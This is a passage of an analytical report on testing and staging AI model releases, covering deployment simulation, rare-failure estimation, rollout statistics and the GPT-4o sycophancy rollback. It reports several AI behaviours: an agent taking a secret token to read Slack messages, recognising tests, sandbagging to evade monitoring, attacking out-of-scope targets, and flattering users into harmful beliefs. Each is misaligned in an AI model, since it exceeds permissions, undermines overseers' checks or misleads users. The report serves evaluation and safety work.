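They trace most of the largest errors to the test setup, and suspect the main cause was running the new model on different software from what serves ChatGPT. They estimate that the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold with a perfect copy of the live system. They say they have since fixed the software problem, so later forecasts may be much better.

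Only the first set of forecasts, which OpenAI registered on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out, could have informed the launch. Those forecasts were not significantly better than either Challenging Prompts or the no-change forecast. The table shows a second set, which OpenAI registered on 20 April after making the simulation more realistic. GPT-5.4 had been released by then, but no one on the team had looked at the outcomes.

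OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure anything rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. OpenAI sampled roughly 200,000 conversations from each of the older models, so a fault at that rate would turn up about once, and quite possibly not at all. By the rule of three, finding no faults in 200,000 conversations rules out only rates above about 1 in 67,000.

Williams and colleagues set a stricter standard for their claim that GPT-5.4 brought no new kind of misalignment. They assume the audit is certain to catch a new fault only if it appears at least 10 times. With about 700,000 conversations, that covers faults that occur at a rate above roughly 0.003%, or 1 in 35,000. But OpenAI audited those real conversations after the release. With 200,000 simulated conversations, the same standard would cover only faults more common than about 1 in 10,000.

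Outsiders can run a weaker version of the test. Sheahan and Carroll replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. In the main study, forecasts from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's recent private data. But WildChat contains few long tasks with tools, and Sheahan and Carroll found far larger errors for the kinds of misbehaviour most closely tied to such tasks. A regulator could use WildChat to check a chatbot, but should not put much trust in it for an agent.

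### Models that recognise a test

Williams and colleagues also checked whether a model can tell these tests from real use. They had GPT-5.2 sort transcripts of its own work. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from traditional tests as tests, mostly because of obvious signs such as exam-style questions. It gave that label to only 5.4% of real conversations and, in OpenAI's figures, 5.1% of simulated ones.

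A model that can spot a test when asked may not otherwise consider whether it is being tested. So the researchers also searched GPT-5.2's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, for signs that it was thinking about being graded or monitored. They found such reasoning in 62% to 76% of samples from traditional alignment tests, compared with 0.12% in real conversations. The rate in the simulation was again close to the rate in real use. For ordinary chat with that model, replaying real conversations seems to have largely solved the problem of the model recognizing tests.

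Agents are harder to test this way because they search files, run programs and send messages. If the developer connects an unreleased agent to live systems, the test could cause the damage it is meant to predict. OpenAI therefore has another model simulate the tools' responses. At first, an AI judge asked to pick the real run from a pair chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. That rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, once the simulator had access to the original run, the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only versions of online services.

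OpenAI used this method on Astra before its release in September 2026. It replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks and counted actions to which a reasonable user would strongly object. It found 34 by Astra and 73 by GPT-5.6 Sol. In one of Astra's, a user had asked it to find out why notifications were arriving twice, and Astra took a secret token from a running service and used the token to read Slack messages.

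But Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of the simulated runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from a mix of models. When OpenAI excluded the tasks on which either model had expressed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This suggests that Astra is better behaved, unless it recognises tests without saying so in its reasoning. That is a real concern because Astra can control what it writes there better than earlier models could. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), when testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected.

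Apollo found even more awareness in its own artificial scenarios, where it appeared in 41% of Astra's samples at one reasoning setting and 51% at the highest. Apollo had only three days for the work, and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way. Its result for falsified labels therefore deserves less confidence than it would based on the number of runs alone.

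Recognising a test can also make a model look worse. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated hacking challenges in which it could apparently reach the internet. Astra attacked targets outside its assignment in 60 of 499 runs, and in 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly. Astra often considered in its reasoning that the environment might be fake. The institute doesn't yet know whether it would have attacked real targets too.

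A model's ability to recognise tests is a better argument for learning from live use than small samples are, since a developer can always collect more samples. Live use removes the artificial setting, but the developer still has to notice the misbehaviour, and OpenAI monitors Astra in live use by reading its chain of thought, which Astra has become better at controlling.

### Failures too rare to sample

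Testing with randomly chosen questions becomes impractical when faults are rare. Measuring a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 with a standard error of 1% of that rate takes about 100 million questions. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) describes a method that reaches similar precision with a much smaller sample, at failure rates of roughly 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000. The method uses a small first round to find which kinds of question the model tends to fail, then draws more of those and corrects the final estimate for the oversampling.

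Angell and colleagues apply the same idea to replies. They alter the model's internal activity to make harmful replies more common, sample from the altered model, and correct for the change. If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely as the real one to write a reply, that reply counts as a thousandth of a reply. They could estimate a risk of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples, and needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than sampling from the real model directly. They also found that innocent rewording could change a request's risk by several orders of magnitude, so a developer has to test many wordings, however precise each estimate is.

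Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, go further and predict risks at a scale they haven't sampled. For each query in a test set, they measure the probability that it produces the bad behaviour, even if that is one in a million. They then track how the highest of these probabilities grows as the set gets larger. Its logarithm tends to follow a power law in the number of queries. In an invented example, the worst of 100 queries produces the behaviour with probability 10⁻⁸, and the worst of 1,000 with probability 10⁻⁴. The exponent halves when the number of queries grows tenfold, so the method predicts 10⁻² for the worst of 10,000 and 10⁻¹, or one in ten, for the worst of 100,000.

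In a test of this method on requests for instructions for making dangerous chemicals and biological substances, 86% of the forecasts made from 900 queries were within a factor of ten of the true risk at 90,000. Forecasts this accurate can show that a problem is coming, but a forecast of 1 in 1,000 could mean anything from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000. Each forecast also depends on only the ten riskiest test queries and assumes that users' queries will be like the tested ones.

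*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to estimate, in steps, how often a model shows an extreme behaviour. The method needs only the model's prompts and replies, so outsiders can use it. The researchers estimated how often artificial prompts make Claude Sonnet 4.6 produce at least 20,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). They took the tenth of prompts with the longest replies, generated similar prompts, kept the top tenth again, and repeated this once more. About a third of the last group reached 20,000 tokens, so the estimate was 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about 1 in 3,000. The whole procedure used 3,700 prompts.

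With open models, switching the small helper model that generates the prompts changed the result by up to a hundredfold. Eshra and colleagues therefore warn against reading these figures as rates in real use. The figures could still help with an update, since a developer can give the old and new versions the same artificial prompts and see whether the extreme behaviour has become more common.

All four methods require someone to name the behaviour in advance and find a way to score it. They can show that a known danger is rarer or more common than it looks, but to find a kind of fault nobody has thought of, a developer still depends on something like the audit in deployment simulation.

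### Shorter delays, and the effects that tests leave out

Better tests weaken the case for a looser gate because they make a strict one less work to run. Once OpenAI has built the simulation, it can reuse past conversations and existing graders for each update, and widen the search by spending more on computing instead of having people write new tests.

In the earlier worked example, ten days of extra testing cost $1 million in lost benefit, and the looser gate paid off if a fault would reach fewer than 23 million user-days. If a faster test caught the same faults in two days, waiting would cost only $200,000 and the break-even point would drop to 3 million user-days. A first stage of 1 million people for three days produces that much exposure, so the looser gate would gain nothing even if the fault never spread beyond that stage.

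Testing a new model on old conversations works best for routine updates, because those conversations contain only what people asked the old model, and a new ability may lead them to ask for different things. It also finds only faults that show up in a single reply. The simulation stops there, so it can't show how a person would respond or where the conversation would go. In early experiments, OpenAI simulated several turns and found that its estimates didn't improve much. But those estimates count bad replies, and someone can become dependent on a chatbot through hundreds of replies that each look harmless.

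OpenAI tests longer conversations about mental health, self-harm and emotional reliance with a simulated user who reacts to the model's messages. The score is the share of the model's messages that comply with policy, and OpenAI reports that Astra did better than Sol on all three topics. A simulated user can show that a model starts to encourage dependence late in a long conversation, but not whether real people sleep less, see fewer friends or trust their own judgement less after a month with the new version.

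To measure that, a developer has to follow real people over time, ideally in a long A/B test. This is a good reason to learn from live use, but it gives little support to looser release tests, because an effect that takes a month to appear will not show in a first stage that lasts three days.

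## Planning the stages: how many users, how long, and when to stop

A staged rollout protects people only from faults that the company notices before it widens access. Before launch, the company has to decide who and how many people get the update first, how long each stage lasts, and what result would stop the rollout. Web companies have published detailed methods for this, but they developed them for features that might crash an app or reduce sales, and some of the defaults would be unsafe for a chatbot.

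### Who gets the update first

The first stage can be a shadow deployment, which exposes no users to the update. In *Governed Capability Evolution*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) tried this with new skills for a simulated robot and report that the shadow stage revealed 40% of upgrade faults invisible to tests in an isolated environment. A shadow stage would probably add less for a chatbot whose developer already replays recent conversations before launch, since both methods show only the new model's next reply.

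Employees are the usual next choice, because they can describe a fault precisely and the company can reach them at once. But they may not use the product as customers do. Anthropic's staff missed all three faults that made Claude Code worse in spring 2026. According to InfoQ (2026), the staff were running different builds from the public, and one fault appeared only in stale sessions. Anthropic now wants more of its staff to use the exact public build.

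Volunteers have agreed to take the risk, but they are likely to be enthusiasts who know a chatbot's weaknesses. A model that flatters or misleads people may therefore harm them less than others, such as someone who talks to the chatbot every night out of loneliness and may never sign up for a trial.

A stage limited to vetted organisations suits updates whose main danger is misuse, or damage by an agent with access to files and accounts. These organisations can keep logs, and a contract can require them to report faults. But their staff mostly use the model for work, so this stage reveals little about how the update behaves in private conversations about health, money or relationships.

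Only a random sample represents all users. With random selection, a later difference between users who got the update and those who didn't probably comes from the update and not from the kind of people in each group. But the people selected haven't agreed to go first, and the sample contains few of those most at risk. If one user in 100,000 is in a mental health crisis on a given day, a stage of 1 million users includes about ten people in crisis that day.

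It seems sensible to start with staff and volunteers, who can find faults that people notice and describe, and then move to random users to find faults that show up only as a change in a rate. A company can also leave a random half of its volunteers on the old version, which makes the comparison fair, but only for people like the volunteers. *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (Zhao, Liu and Deb, 2019) describes a system at Uber and gives the example of a feature tested in a couple of cities and then released in all of them, where it may affect kinds of people who were rare in the test.

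### How many conversations a comparison needs

A clean test puts an upper limit on a fault's rate, by the rule of three. In live use the company usually wants to know something else: whether the fault is more common under the new version than under the old one. The number of conversations this takes, in each group, is roughly

**n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²**

where p₁ is the old rate and p₂ the new one. The factor 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)². The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% in a two-sided test, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the change if it is real.

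| Change in the rate | Conversations per group |
|---|---|
| From 1 to 2 in 1,000 | 23,500 |
| From 1 to 2 in 10,000 | 235,000 |
| From 1 to 2 in 100,000 | 2.35 million |
| From 1 to 1.1 in 10,000 | 16.5 million |

In each of the first three rows, the company would expect about 24 bad conversations in the old group and 47 in the new one. It needs enough bad conversations, and the rarer they are, the more ordinary ones it has to go through to find them.

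If 5 million people have a large chatbot's update and each has one conversation a day, even the third row takes only half a day. But the formula assumes that a grader judges every conversation correctly. Suppose an AI grader wrongly flags one good conversation in 1,000. If the real rate rises from 1 to 2 in 10,000, the flagged rate rises from about 11 to 12 in 10,000, and the company needs 1.8 million conversations per group instead of 235,000.

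The formula also assumes that conversations are independent, but one person may have dozens of similar ones. Zhao and colleagues tested this by randomly splitting a week of real data into two groups that had received the same product. A test that treated every observation as independent raised false alarms more than 5% of the time. The rate fell below 5% when they estimated the random variation from whole groups of users.

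The two groups should also be the same size at every stage. In Uber's example plan, 1% of users get the new feature on the first day, another 1% serve as the comparison group, and Uber leaves the other 98% out of the analysis. Comparing the 1% with everyone else can mislead once the shares change. Suppose a harmless update goes to 1% of users on Friday and 50% on Saturday, and bad conversations are twice as common on Saturday under either version. If traffic is the same on both days, the update's pooled rate of bad conversations would be 48% higher than the old version's, because nearly all of the update's conversations were on Saturday.

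Xu, Duan and Huang (2018), in *SQR*, describe how LinkedIn plans its stages. A comparison is most precise when half the users have each version, so they use stages of 1%, 5%, 10% and 25% only to limit risk, and measure an update's effects at 50%. In a replay of 484 past experiments, their method would have stopped 29% before the 50% stage, and nearly half of those would have reached 25%. These late stops are partly by design, since the method treats the same drop in a metric as riskier when more people would face it. Even so, passing the 1% stage was weak evidence that an experiment would pass the later ones.

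### How long each stage lasts

Take an invented product with 500 million users, and an update with a fault that causes one serious harm per million user-days. The company gives the update to 1% of users for seven days, then to 10% for seven days, then to everyone. The number of people harmed depends on the day when the company recognises the fault and reverts the update:

| Day of reversal | Harmed with stages | Harmed without stages |
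|---|---|---|
| 7 | 35 | 3,500 |
| 14 | 385 | 7,000 |
| 21 | 3,885 | 10,500 |
| 30 | 8,385 | 15,000 |

The stages prevent 99% of the harm if the company acts on day 7, but only 44% if it acts on day 30. By day 30, everyone has had the update for 16 days, and those days account for 8,000 of the 8,385 cases. Stages protect people only if they last longer than the detection delay, the time from when users are first exposed to a fault to when the developer recognizes it.

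That delay has two parts. The company first has to collect enough data. If the comparison needs *N* user-days in each group and the stage has *s* users, this takes N/s days. It also has to wait for harms to show up in its figures, because people may not complain or seek help at once. If that lag is *L* days, a stage should last at least

**N/s + L**

In the example, suppose the same kind of harm already occurs once per million user-days under the old version, so the fault doubles the rate. The sample-size formula then gives *N* as 23.5 million user-days. A stage of 5 million people collects them in 4.7 days, which leaves a little over two days of the first week for the lag. If the lag is really two weeks, the stage has to last almost 19 days, and the fault harms about 94 people before the company knows. Starting with 10% of users would shorten the stage to 14.5 days, but the fault would harm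 over 700 people. With no lag, it would harm about 24 people at either stage size, since both need the same amount of data. A small first stage is therefore most valuable for faults that take a long time to show.

Some effects also take days or weeks to measure properly. Xu and colleagues warn that a one-day experiment gives results biased towards heavy users, who are the most likely to turn up on any given day. LinkedIn runs its 50% stage for at least a week, and longer if an effect wears off as users get used to a change. Microsoft Azure calls the wait at each stage "bake time" and notes that some faults in its cloud services appear only after several days.

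Uber's example plan expands a release to 1%, 5%, 20%, 50% and then 100% of users, one stage per day. OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025 reached all users about a day after its rollout began. A rollout that fast can reveal a fault that crashes an app, but not one that users start to complain about after a weekend.

Zhao and colleagues compare three ways to decide when to widen access. The simplest is to follow a fixed schedule unless an alarm goes off. The company can instead wait until it has enough data to detect a drop of a chosen size. Or it can set a limit on the total loss it will accept, and widen access only if the chance of exceeding that limit stays below, say, 10%. In their simulations, this last method exceeded the limit in 10% of runs on artificial data and 12% on real data, compared with 9% and 22% for the faster of two fixed schedules. Uber's engineers still recommend starting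 with a fixed schedule because it is simple and transparent. For a chatbot, a limit on losses would be attractive in principle, but it works only if the company can count the losses during the rollout.

Each extra day in a stage withholds the update's benefits from everyone still waiting, as the earlier inequality showed. A small stage can also do more damage than a large one if it continues for long without a clear result. In an example from LinkedIn, a feature cuts revenue by 1%, which is too little to detect at 10% of users even after two weeks. Two days at 50% would reveal the drop and lose less revenue, since 14 days at 10% is equivalent to 1.4 days of full release and two days at 50% is equivalent to one.

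Once everyone has the update, no comparison group remains. A company can keep one by leaving a few percent of users on the old version for a month or more, which LinkedIn calls a long-term holdout. A holdout doesn't limit everyone else's exposure, but it may be the only way to measure a slow effect such as growing dependence. Xu and colleagues found that nobody learned anything from most holdouts, so they recommend one only when the company has a definite question to answer.

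### What to measure

Server measures such as crashes, error rates and response times are the easiest to collect, but they miss bad replies. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* describes three infrastructure faults that made Claude's answers worse in August 2025, one of which put odd characters or broken code into some outputs. A monitor that counted only completed requests would have recorded those replies as successes.

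*Towards Automating the AI Operations Lifecycle*, a 2020 IBM paper by Arnold, Boston and colleagues, makes the same point about AI models in general. Automatic rollback requires a meaningful signal of quality, and companies often don't have one for a model in use. The paper proposes predicting a model's accuracy on live traffic and tracking business measures such as click rates and customer satisfaction. That approach is reasonable for a model that approves loans or tags images, but in a chatbot, satisfaction can rise because the model has started telling people what they want to hear.

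So the company needs measures of behaviour too, such as how often an AI grader finds invented facts, flattery or unauthorised actions. The order of an agent's actions can also be informative. InfoQ describes an outside audit in which Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files and found that the tool had shifted from researching a problem first to editing code first. Anthropic's account doesn't confirm everything in her report, but it closely matches the symptoms she described.

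An average can hide serious harm to a few users. Suppose 0.1% of conversations concern self-harm, and an update doubles the rate of bad replies in those from 1% to 2%. If the rate stays at 1% everywhere else, the overall rate rises from 1% to 1.001%. Detecting that increase would take about 1.6 billion conversations per group. If the company counts the self-harm conversations separately, it needs only 2,300 per group, which it can find among 2.3 million conversations of all kinds. It has to choose such categories in advance, though, because searching hundreds of them afterwards will turn up a few that look worse by chance.

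LinkedIn's formula for risk is reasonable for websites but can go wrong for AI models. It multiplies the relative change in a metric by the share of users the feature affects and by the share who would receive it. A feature that only affects people with an old version of the app therefore counts as less risky than one that affects everybody. The formula sets a minimum for both shares, so a very bad change still counts as too risky when it affects only a few people. But a company that used the formula for a chatbot would have to set those minimums high enough to protect small groups of vulnerable users.

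Averages can also mislead when several changes overlap. The three changes behind Claude Code's decline reached different parts of its traffic on different schedules. Together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline, which Anthropic at first found hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback. Releasing each change separately to its own group, with a matching comparison group, would have made the causes easier to separate. Uber does this for each feature and can run many rollouts in parallel.

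### How often to look, and when to stop

A stop rule is a condition, written before the rollout, that halts or reverses it. The simplest rule stops the rollout when a standard significance test shows that the update is worse. That test has a 5% chance of a false alarm only if the company looks at the data once, at a sample size it fixed beforehand. In practice, people check a dashboard repeatedly, and each check raises the overall chance that random variation will trigger a false alarm.

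Johari, Pekelis and Walsh (2015) show in *Always Valid Inference* that someone who keeps checking an ordinary test indefinitely, and stops the first time it shows significance, is certain to get a false alarm eventually. Even with 10,000 observations, the rate of false alarms can more than double. In a simulation in *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026), checking ordinary tests after every ten survey respondents also produced a false alarm rate far above 5%. False alarms matter for safety as well as speed, because engineers who have investigated several of them may dismiss the next alarm.

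Sequential tests limit false alarms under repeated checking by requiring stronger evidence at each check. Checking less often would also reduce false alarms, but it would leave users exposed to a bad update for longer. Zhao and colleagues use a sequential test called the mixture sequential probability ratio test. After each new batch of data, the test calculates how probable the data would be if the two versions differed, averaged over a range of possible differences, and divides this by how probable the data would be if the versions were the same. The alarm goes off when the ratio reaches 20. If the versions don't differ, the chance that the ratio ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often anyone checks.

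A sequential test needs a larger sample in the worst case. By Zhao and colleagues' approximation, an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1 to 2 in 10,000 takes up to 380,000 conversations per group, compared with 235,000 for a test that checks the data once. But the average is about 233,000, because the sequential test can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. This assumes that the company tuned the test to roughly the right size of effect. Sequential methods are practical at scale. *Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform* (Maharaj, Sinha and colleagues, 2023) describes a commercial service from Adobe that uses them.

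Watching many metrics produces false alarms, just as looking many times does. LinkedIn follows more than 100 metrics for most experiments, and at a 5% threshold a harmless update would set off about five alarms. LinkedIn therefore makes the threshold stricter as the number of metrics grows. A company should probably exclude the few metrics of severe harm from this correction, so that adding 50 minor metrics doesn't make a dangerous fault harder to detect.

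A company also has to decide whether it would rather risk expanding a bad update or holding back a good one. In its early stages, LinkedIn accepted up to a 20% chance of expanding the rollout of a feature that was too risky, and only a 1% chance of holding back one that was fine, because it could identify bad experiments quickly. If the data were still inconclusive after seven days, its system recommended expanding anyway. But when a fault is rare or slow to appear, inconclusive data are likely whether or not the fault exists. Zhao and colleagues point out that the absence of an alarm may only mean that the sample is still too small. A company that relies on staged rollout to catch faults that looser release tests miss should therefore wait when the results are inconclusive.

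Some stop rules don't require statistics. One confirmed case of an agent deleting a customer's files without permission could be enough to halt a rollout, regardless of average results.

A stop rule is of little use if the team can change it once the results come in. A team that has worked on an update for months will be tempted to call a 2% limit too strict when a measure rises by 2.1%. At LinkedIn, the owners of each metric set the limits, and the plan becomes read-only once the site's reliability engineers and other key people have approved it. If a measure turns out to be faulty, the team can write a new rule, but it should record why and start the stage again.

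### Automatic halts at Microsoft, and who may overrule them

*Gandalf* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) describes a Microsoft system of the same name that monitors updates to the software behind Azure, the company's cloud service, and automatically stops bad rollouts. A new version goes through internal test environments and small trial regions before it reaches the main regions. Gandalf collects crashes, restarts, failed requests and performance data, and uses the past 30 days to estimate how many faults of each kind to expect. It treats a count more than four standard deviations from that estimate as abnormal.

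With over 300 deployments a day, Gandalf also has to identify which one caused a fault. Each fault counts as a vote against the components updated on the same machine before it, and as a vote in favour of those updated only afterwards. Gandalf then checks whether the fault occurs mainly where the suspected update has been deployed. If enough machines or customers are affected, it stops the rollout and sends the evidence to the responsible team.

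Gandalf makes these decisions at two speeds. A fast analysis covers the hour before and after each deployment and takes about five minutes, while a slower one covers 30 days. In one case, machines in a small trial region began to crash 24 to 72 hours after an update to their network software, and Gandalf still traced the crashes to that update.

Over eight months in 2018, Gandalf caught 155 critical failures in updates to the machines that run customers' software. About 92% of its alarms there were correct, and no bad update caused a major outage. Among more than 1,200 regional deployments of Azure's management services, it raised 39 alarms, two of them false, and missed two real faults. One miss was due to incomplete logs, and in the other the faulty component reported only a generic timeout. These are Microsoft's own figures, but they are strong evidence that automatic halting works when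 faults leave a clear trace.

Chatbots have no equivalent for most of this, because a harmful reply usually leaves no such trace and the harm may happen days later in someone's home. The closest substitute is an AI grader that reads conversations, but graders make mistakes and can read only the conversations the company is allowed to inspect. Even Gandalf relied on engineers' judgment. When Microsoft removed the weights that engineers had given to new kinds of fault, the share of real faults Gandalf caught fell by 73%.

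For this reason, a company can probably automate only part of its stop rule and has to leave the rest to people, as in the Australian standard described earlier, the Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 36*. Someone then needs the authority to continue after an alarm, which can be dangerous, as one of Gandalf's cases shows. Gandalf halted an update to a service that allocates computing resources because another component had begun to fail. The team was sure from experience that its update hadn't caused the failures, so the release manager asked to bypass the halt. When Gandalf raised the same alarm at the next stage, the team investigated and found that the update was the cause. The team had a fix in place by the time customers in the trial regions reported problems.

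The manager's mistake did little damage because the next stage was also small and the fault showed up again during it. If a chatbot fault is slow to appear, the next alarm might come after everyone has the update. It seems safer to let anyone on the team halt a rollout, but to require someone outside the team to approve a restart and give reasons in writing.

Urgency is the most common argument for overriding a halt, and sometimes a good one, because a halt can leave people on a version with a known danger. Microsoft faced this in early 2018, when it had to quickly fix the Meltdown and Spectre security flaws on millions of machines. It tuned Gandalf to miss as few problems as possible, accepted more false alarms, and had enough engineers available to investigate every alarm.

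## Why faults are noticed late: the GPT-4o update of April 2025

Microsoft's Gandalf could halt bad updates because they made machines crash or requests fail. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The update flattered users so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. No server had failed, and users had preferred the new version in tests before launch.

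### From release to rollback

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Altman announced on X that it had improved "both intelligence and personality". Users began complaining right away, according to a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*). One user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential.

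OpenAI watched usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. The company edited the system prompt that night and began the day-long rollback on Monday.

OpenAI found that, besides giving silly praise, the model validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced negative emotions. It acknowledged that this could affect mental health. These effects are harder to notice than absurd praise for a joke idea such as a cereal cafe, because someone who is angry with a relative and hears that the anger is justified may think the chatbot has given good advice.

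OpenAI took about three days to recognise the fault, counting from the start of the rollout on the Thursday. But some users had already received the new version in an earlier A/B test, and OpenAI hasn't said how long that test ran, so the actual delay was longer by an unknown amount.

A milder form of the same fault took at least a month to notice. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that employees called the April version HH, and that the company rolled back to GG, a version from late March. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote at the time that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. OpenAI didn't want to go back further because GG was better at mathematics, science and coding than the versions before it. OpenAI described the restored version as more balanced, which may well be true compared with HH, but Altman considered it too flattering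 as well.

A warning came in March, when Altman and other leaders received puzzling emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe to them. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. No server had crashed, nobody had filed a bug report, and most of the people writing in were presumably delighted.

### What OpenAI thinks went wrong in training

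The update combined several changes, including ways to make better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that each may have contributed to the sycophancy when combined.

The change OpenAI explained most fully was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies. The signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people sometimes give better ratings to replies that agree with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This weakening is the dilution described earlier.

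Stored memories may have made the effects of sycophancy worse for some users. OpenAI had seen cases of this but had no evidence that it happened broadly. In its first post, OpenAI said more generally that the problem arose because it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries give a similar account from inside the company, where teams concluded they had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. OpenAI hasn't published an experiment that removes the changes one at a time, so how much of the fault came from the thumbs signal is unknown.

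Withdrawing the update did not solve the training problem. Experts told Fortune (2025) that the whole industry had the same problem and that there was no easy fix, because fully dealing with sycophancy would take larger changes in how companies develop and train models.

### What each check showed

The offline evaluations, including most of those that tested behaviour, looked good. None of the evaluations used to decide on deployment measured sycophancy. OpenAI researchers were studying related subjects, such as emotional reliance and a model's tendency to mirror its user, but their work was not yet part of the release process.

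This kind of fault was foreseeable. Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that a researcher had described the risk in 2021 and that Anthropic had built an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022. In its own Model Spec, OpenAI told its models to avoid sycophancy. The case is therefore a poor example of a fault that only live use could reveal, since OpenAI could have tested for it but hadn't yet done so.

Users liked the update in the A/B test. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI had narrowed many candidate versions down to a handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety. When OpenAI tested these on some of its users, one version, HH, stood out. Four employees said that people preferred HH's replies and were more likely to come back to it every day.

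Choosing the candidate that users like best can make the fault worse. If five candidates are equally useful and differ only in how much they flatter, users will tend to prefer one of the most flattering. OpenAI had already used people's approval to train the model and to choose among the candidates, and it was about to use it again to decide on the launch. The A/B test was therefore a weaker check than it looked.

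Only the people who tested the model by hand had doubts. OpenAI says some of them felt the behaviour was slightly off but were more concerned about tone and style, and that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in this testing. In the newspaper's account, the warning was more definite. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said the team found HH too eager to keep conversations going and to validate people with over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

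Both accounts could be true if the team discussed sycophancy without recording it as a test result. The difference matters because a named fault is a much stronger reason to delay a launch than a vague feeling. OpenAI also admits that it had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, so anyone trying to work out what felt off could at least have considered it.

OpenAI then had to choose between the measurements and the testers' warning, and it launched the update. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that performance metrics won out, but they don't show that the daily return rate decided it. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* later made the stronger claim that managers overrode the warning because engagement took priority. The evidence supports only the more modest conclusion that return rates had become an important measure at OpenAI and that HH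 did well on them. OpenAI says it was persuaded by the positive response of users who had tried the model.

### Why more data would not have helped

An A/B test protects users only if the thing it measures gets worse when they are worse off. For a fault that people enjoy, this can fail. The result of a preference test is roughly

**measured preference = real improvement + effect of flattery + random error**

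More data reduces only the random error. In an invented example, a new version is slightly less useful than the old one, but flattery more than makes up for this, so that 52% of people prefer the new version in side-by-side comparisons:

| Comparisons | 95% interval for the share who prefer the new version |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 48.9% to 55.1% |
| 10,000 | 51.0% to 53.0% |
| 1 million | 51.9% to 52.1% |

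With 1,000 comparisons, the company can't tell which version people prefer. With a million, it is almost certain, correctly, that they prefer the new one, but it wrongly concludes that the new version is better for them. The sequential tests described earlier wouldn't prevent this mistake, since they control only random error.

A longer test would help only if users tired of the flattery before the test ended. Some would, and a company that followed the same users for a month might see their ratings fall. But others might come to depend on the praise and return more often, which would look like success if the test measured how many users came back each day.

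Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested how people rate more and less sycophantic versions of the same model. They used system prompts to make three versions of GPT-5.4-mini, one objective, one mildly sycophantic and one strongly sycophantic, and included a fourth without such a prompt. In one study, 200 people each discussed three policy questions with one version. In another, 198 people each used one version to get feedback on two emails they had written.

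The researchers also measured accuracy separately, by repeatedly challenging each version's answers to factual questions:

| Version | Accuracy under pressure | How users rated it |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | Less respectful and satisfying than the other three |
| No added prompt | 59.6% | More trustworthy than the objective version |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | No significant difference from the version with no added prompt |

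People rated the most accurate version lower, so a developer who fixed sycophancy might see its model's ratings fall. The quality of the finished emails didn't differ significantly between versions, so the ratings didn't reflect how useful the versions were for writing emails either.

But participants didn't rate the strongly sycophantic version higher than the ordinary one. This limits the explanation, since extra flattery doesn't always win approval. With only about 50 people per version in each study, a small effect could easily have gone unnoticed, and GPT-4o's users had much longer to get used to its behavior. Even if there is no effect, the ratings would still be useless as a warning, because satisfaction barely moved when accuracy fell from about 60% to 9%.

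Complaints are also a mixed signal. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), a study of online discussions, found that about 10% of discussions expressed positive feelings about sycophancy or related behaviour, and 1.3% reported a loss of trust. One person wrote that ChatGPT's flattery had left them "deeply convinced" that a project would succeed, and that they later felt foolish for having trusted it. People like this can't complain during a first rollout stage of a few days, because they don't yet know that anything is wrong.

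A live test can detect sycophancy if someone measures it directly. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the company did so about three months after the rollback. It scored a random sample of replies from early A/B tests and found that sycophancy was 69% less common with GPT-5 than with the latest GPT-4o among free users, and 75% less common among paying users. It found a similar improvement offline, on a fixed set of messages, where the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 to 0.052. The offline result matters more for the gate because it shows that a test without users can measure this fault.

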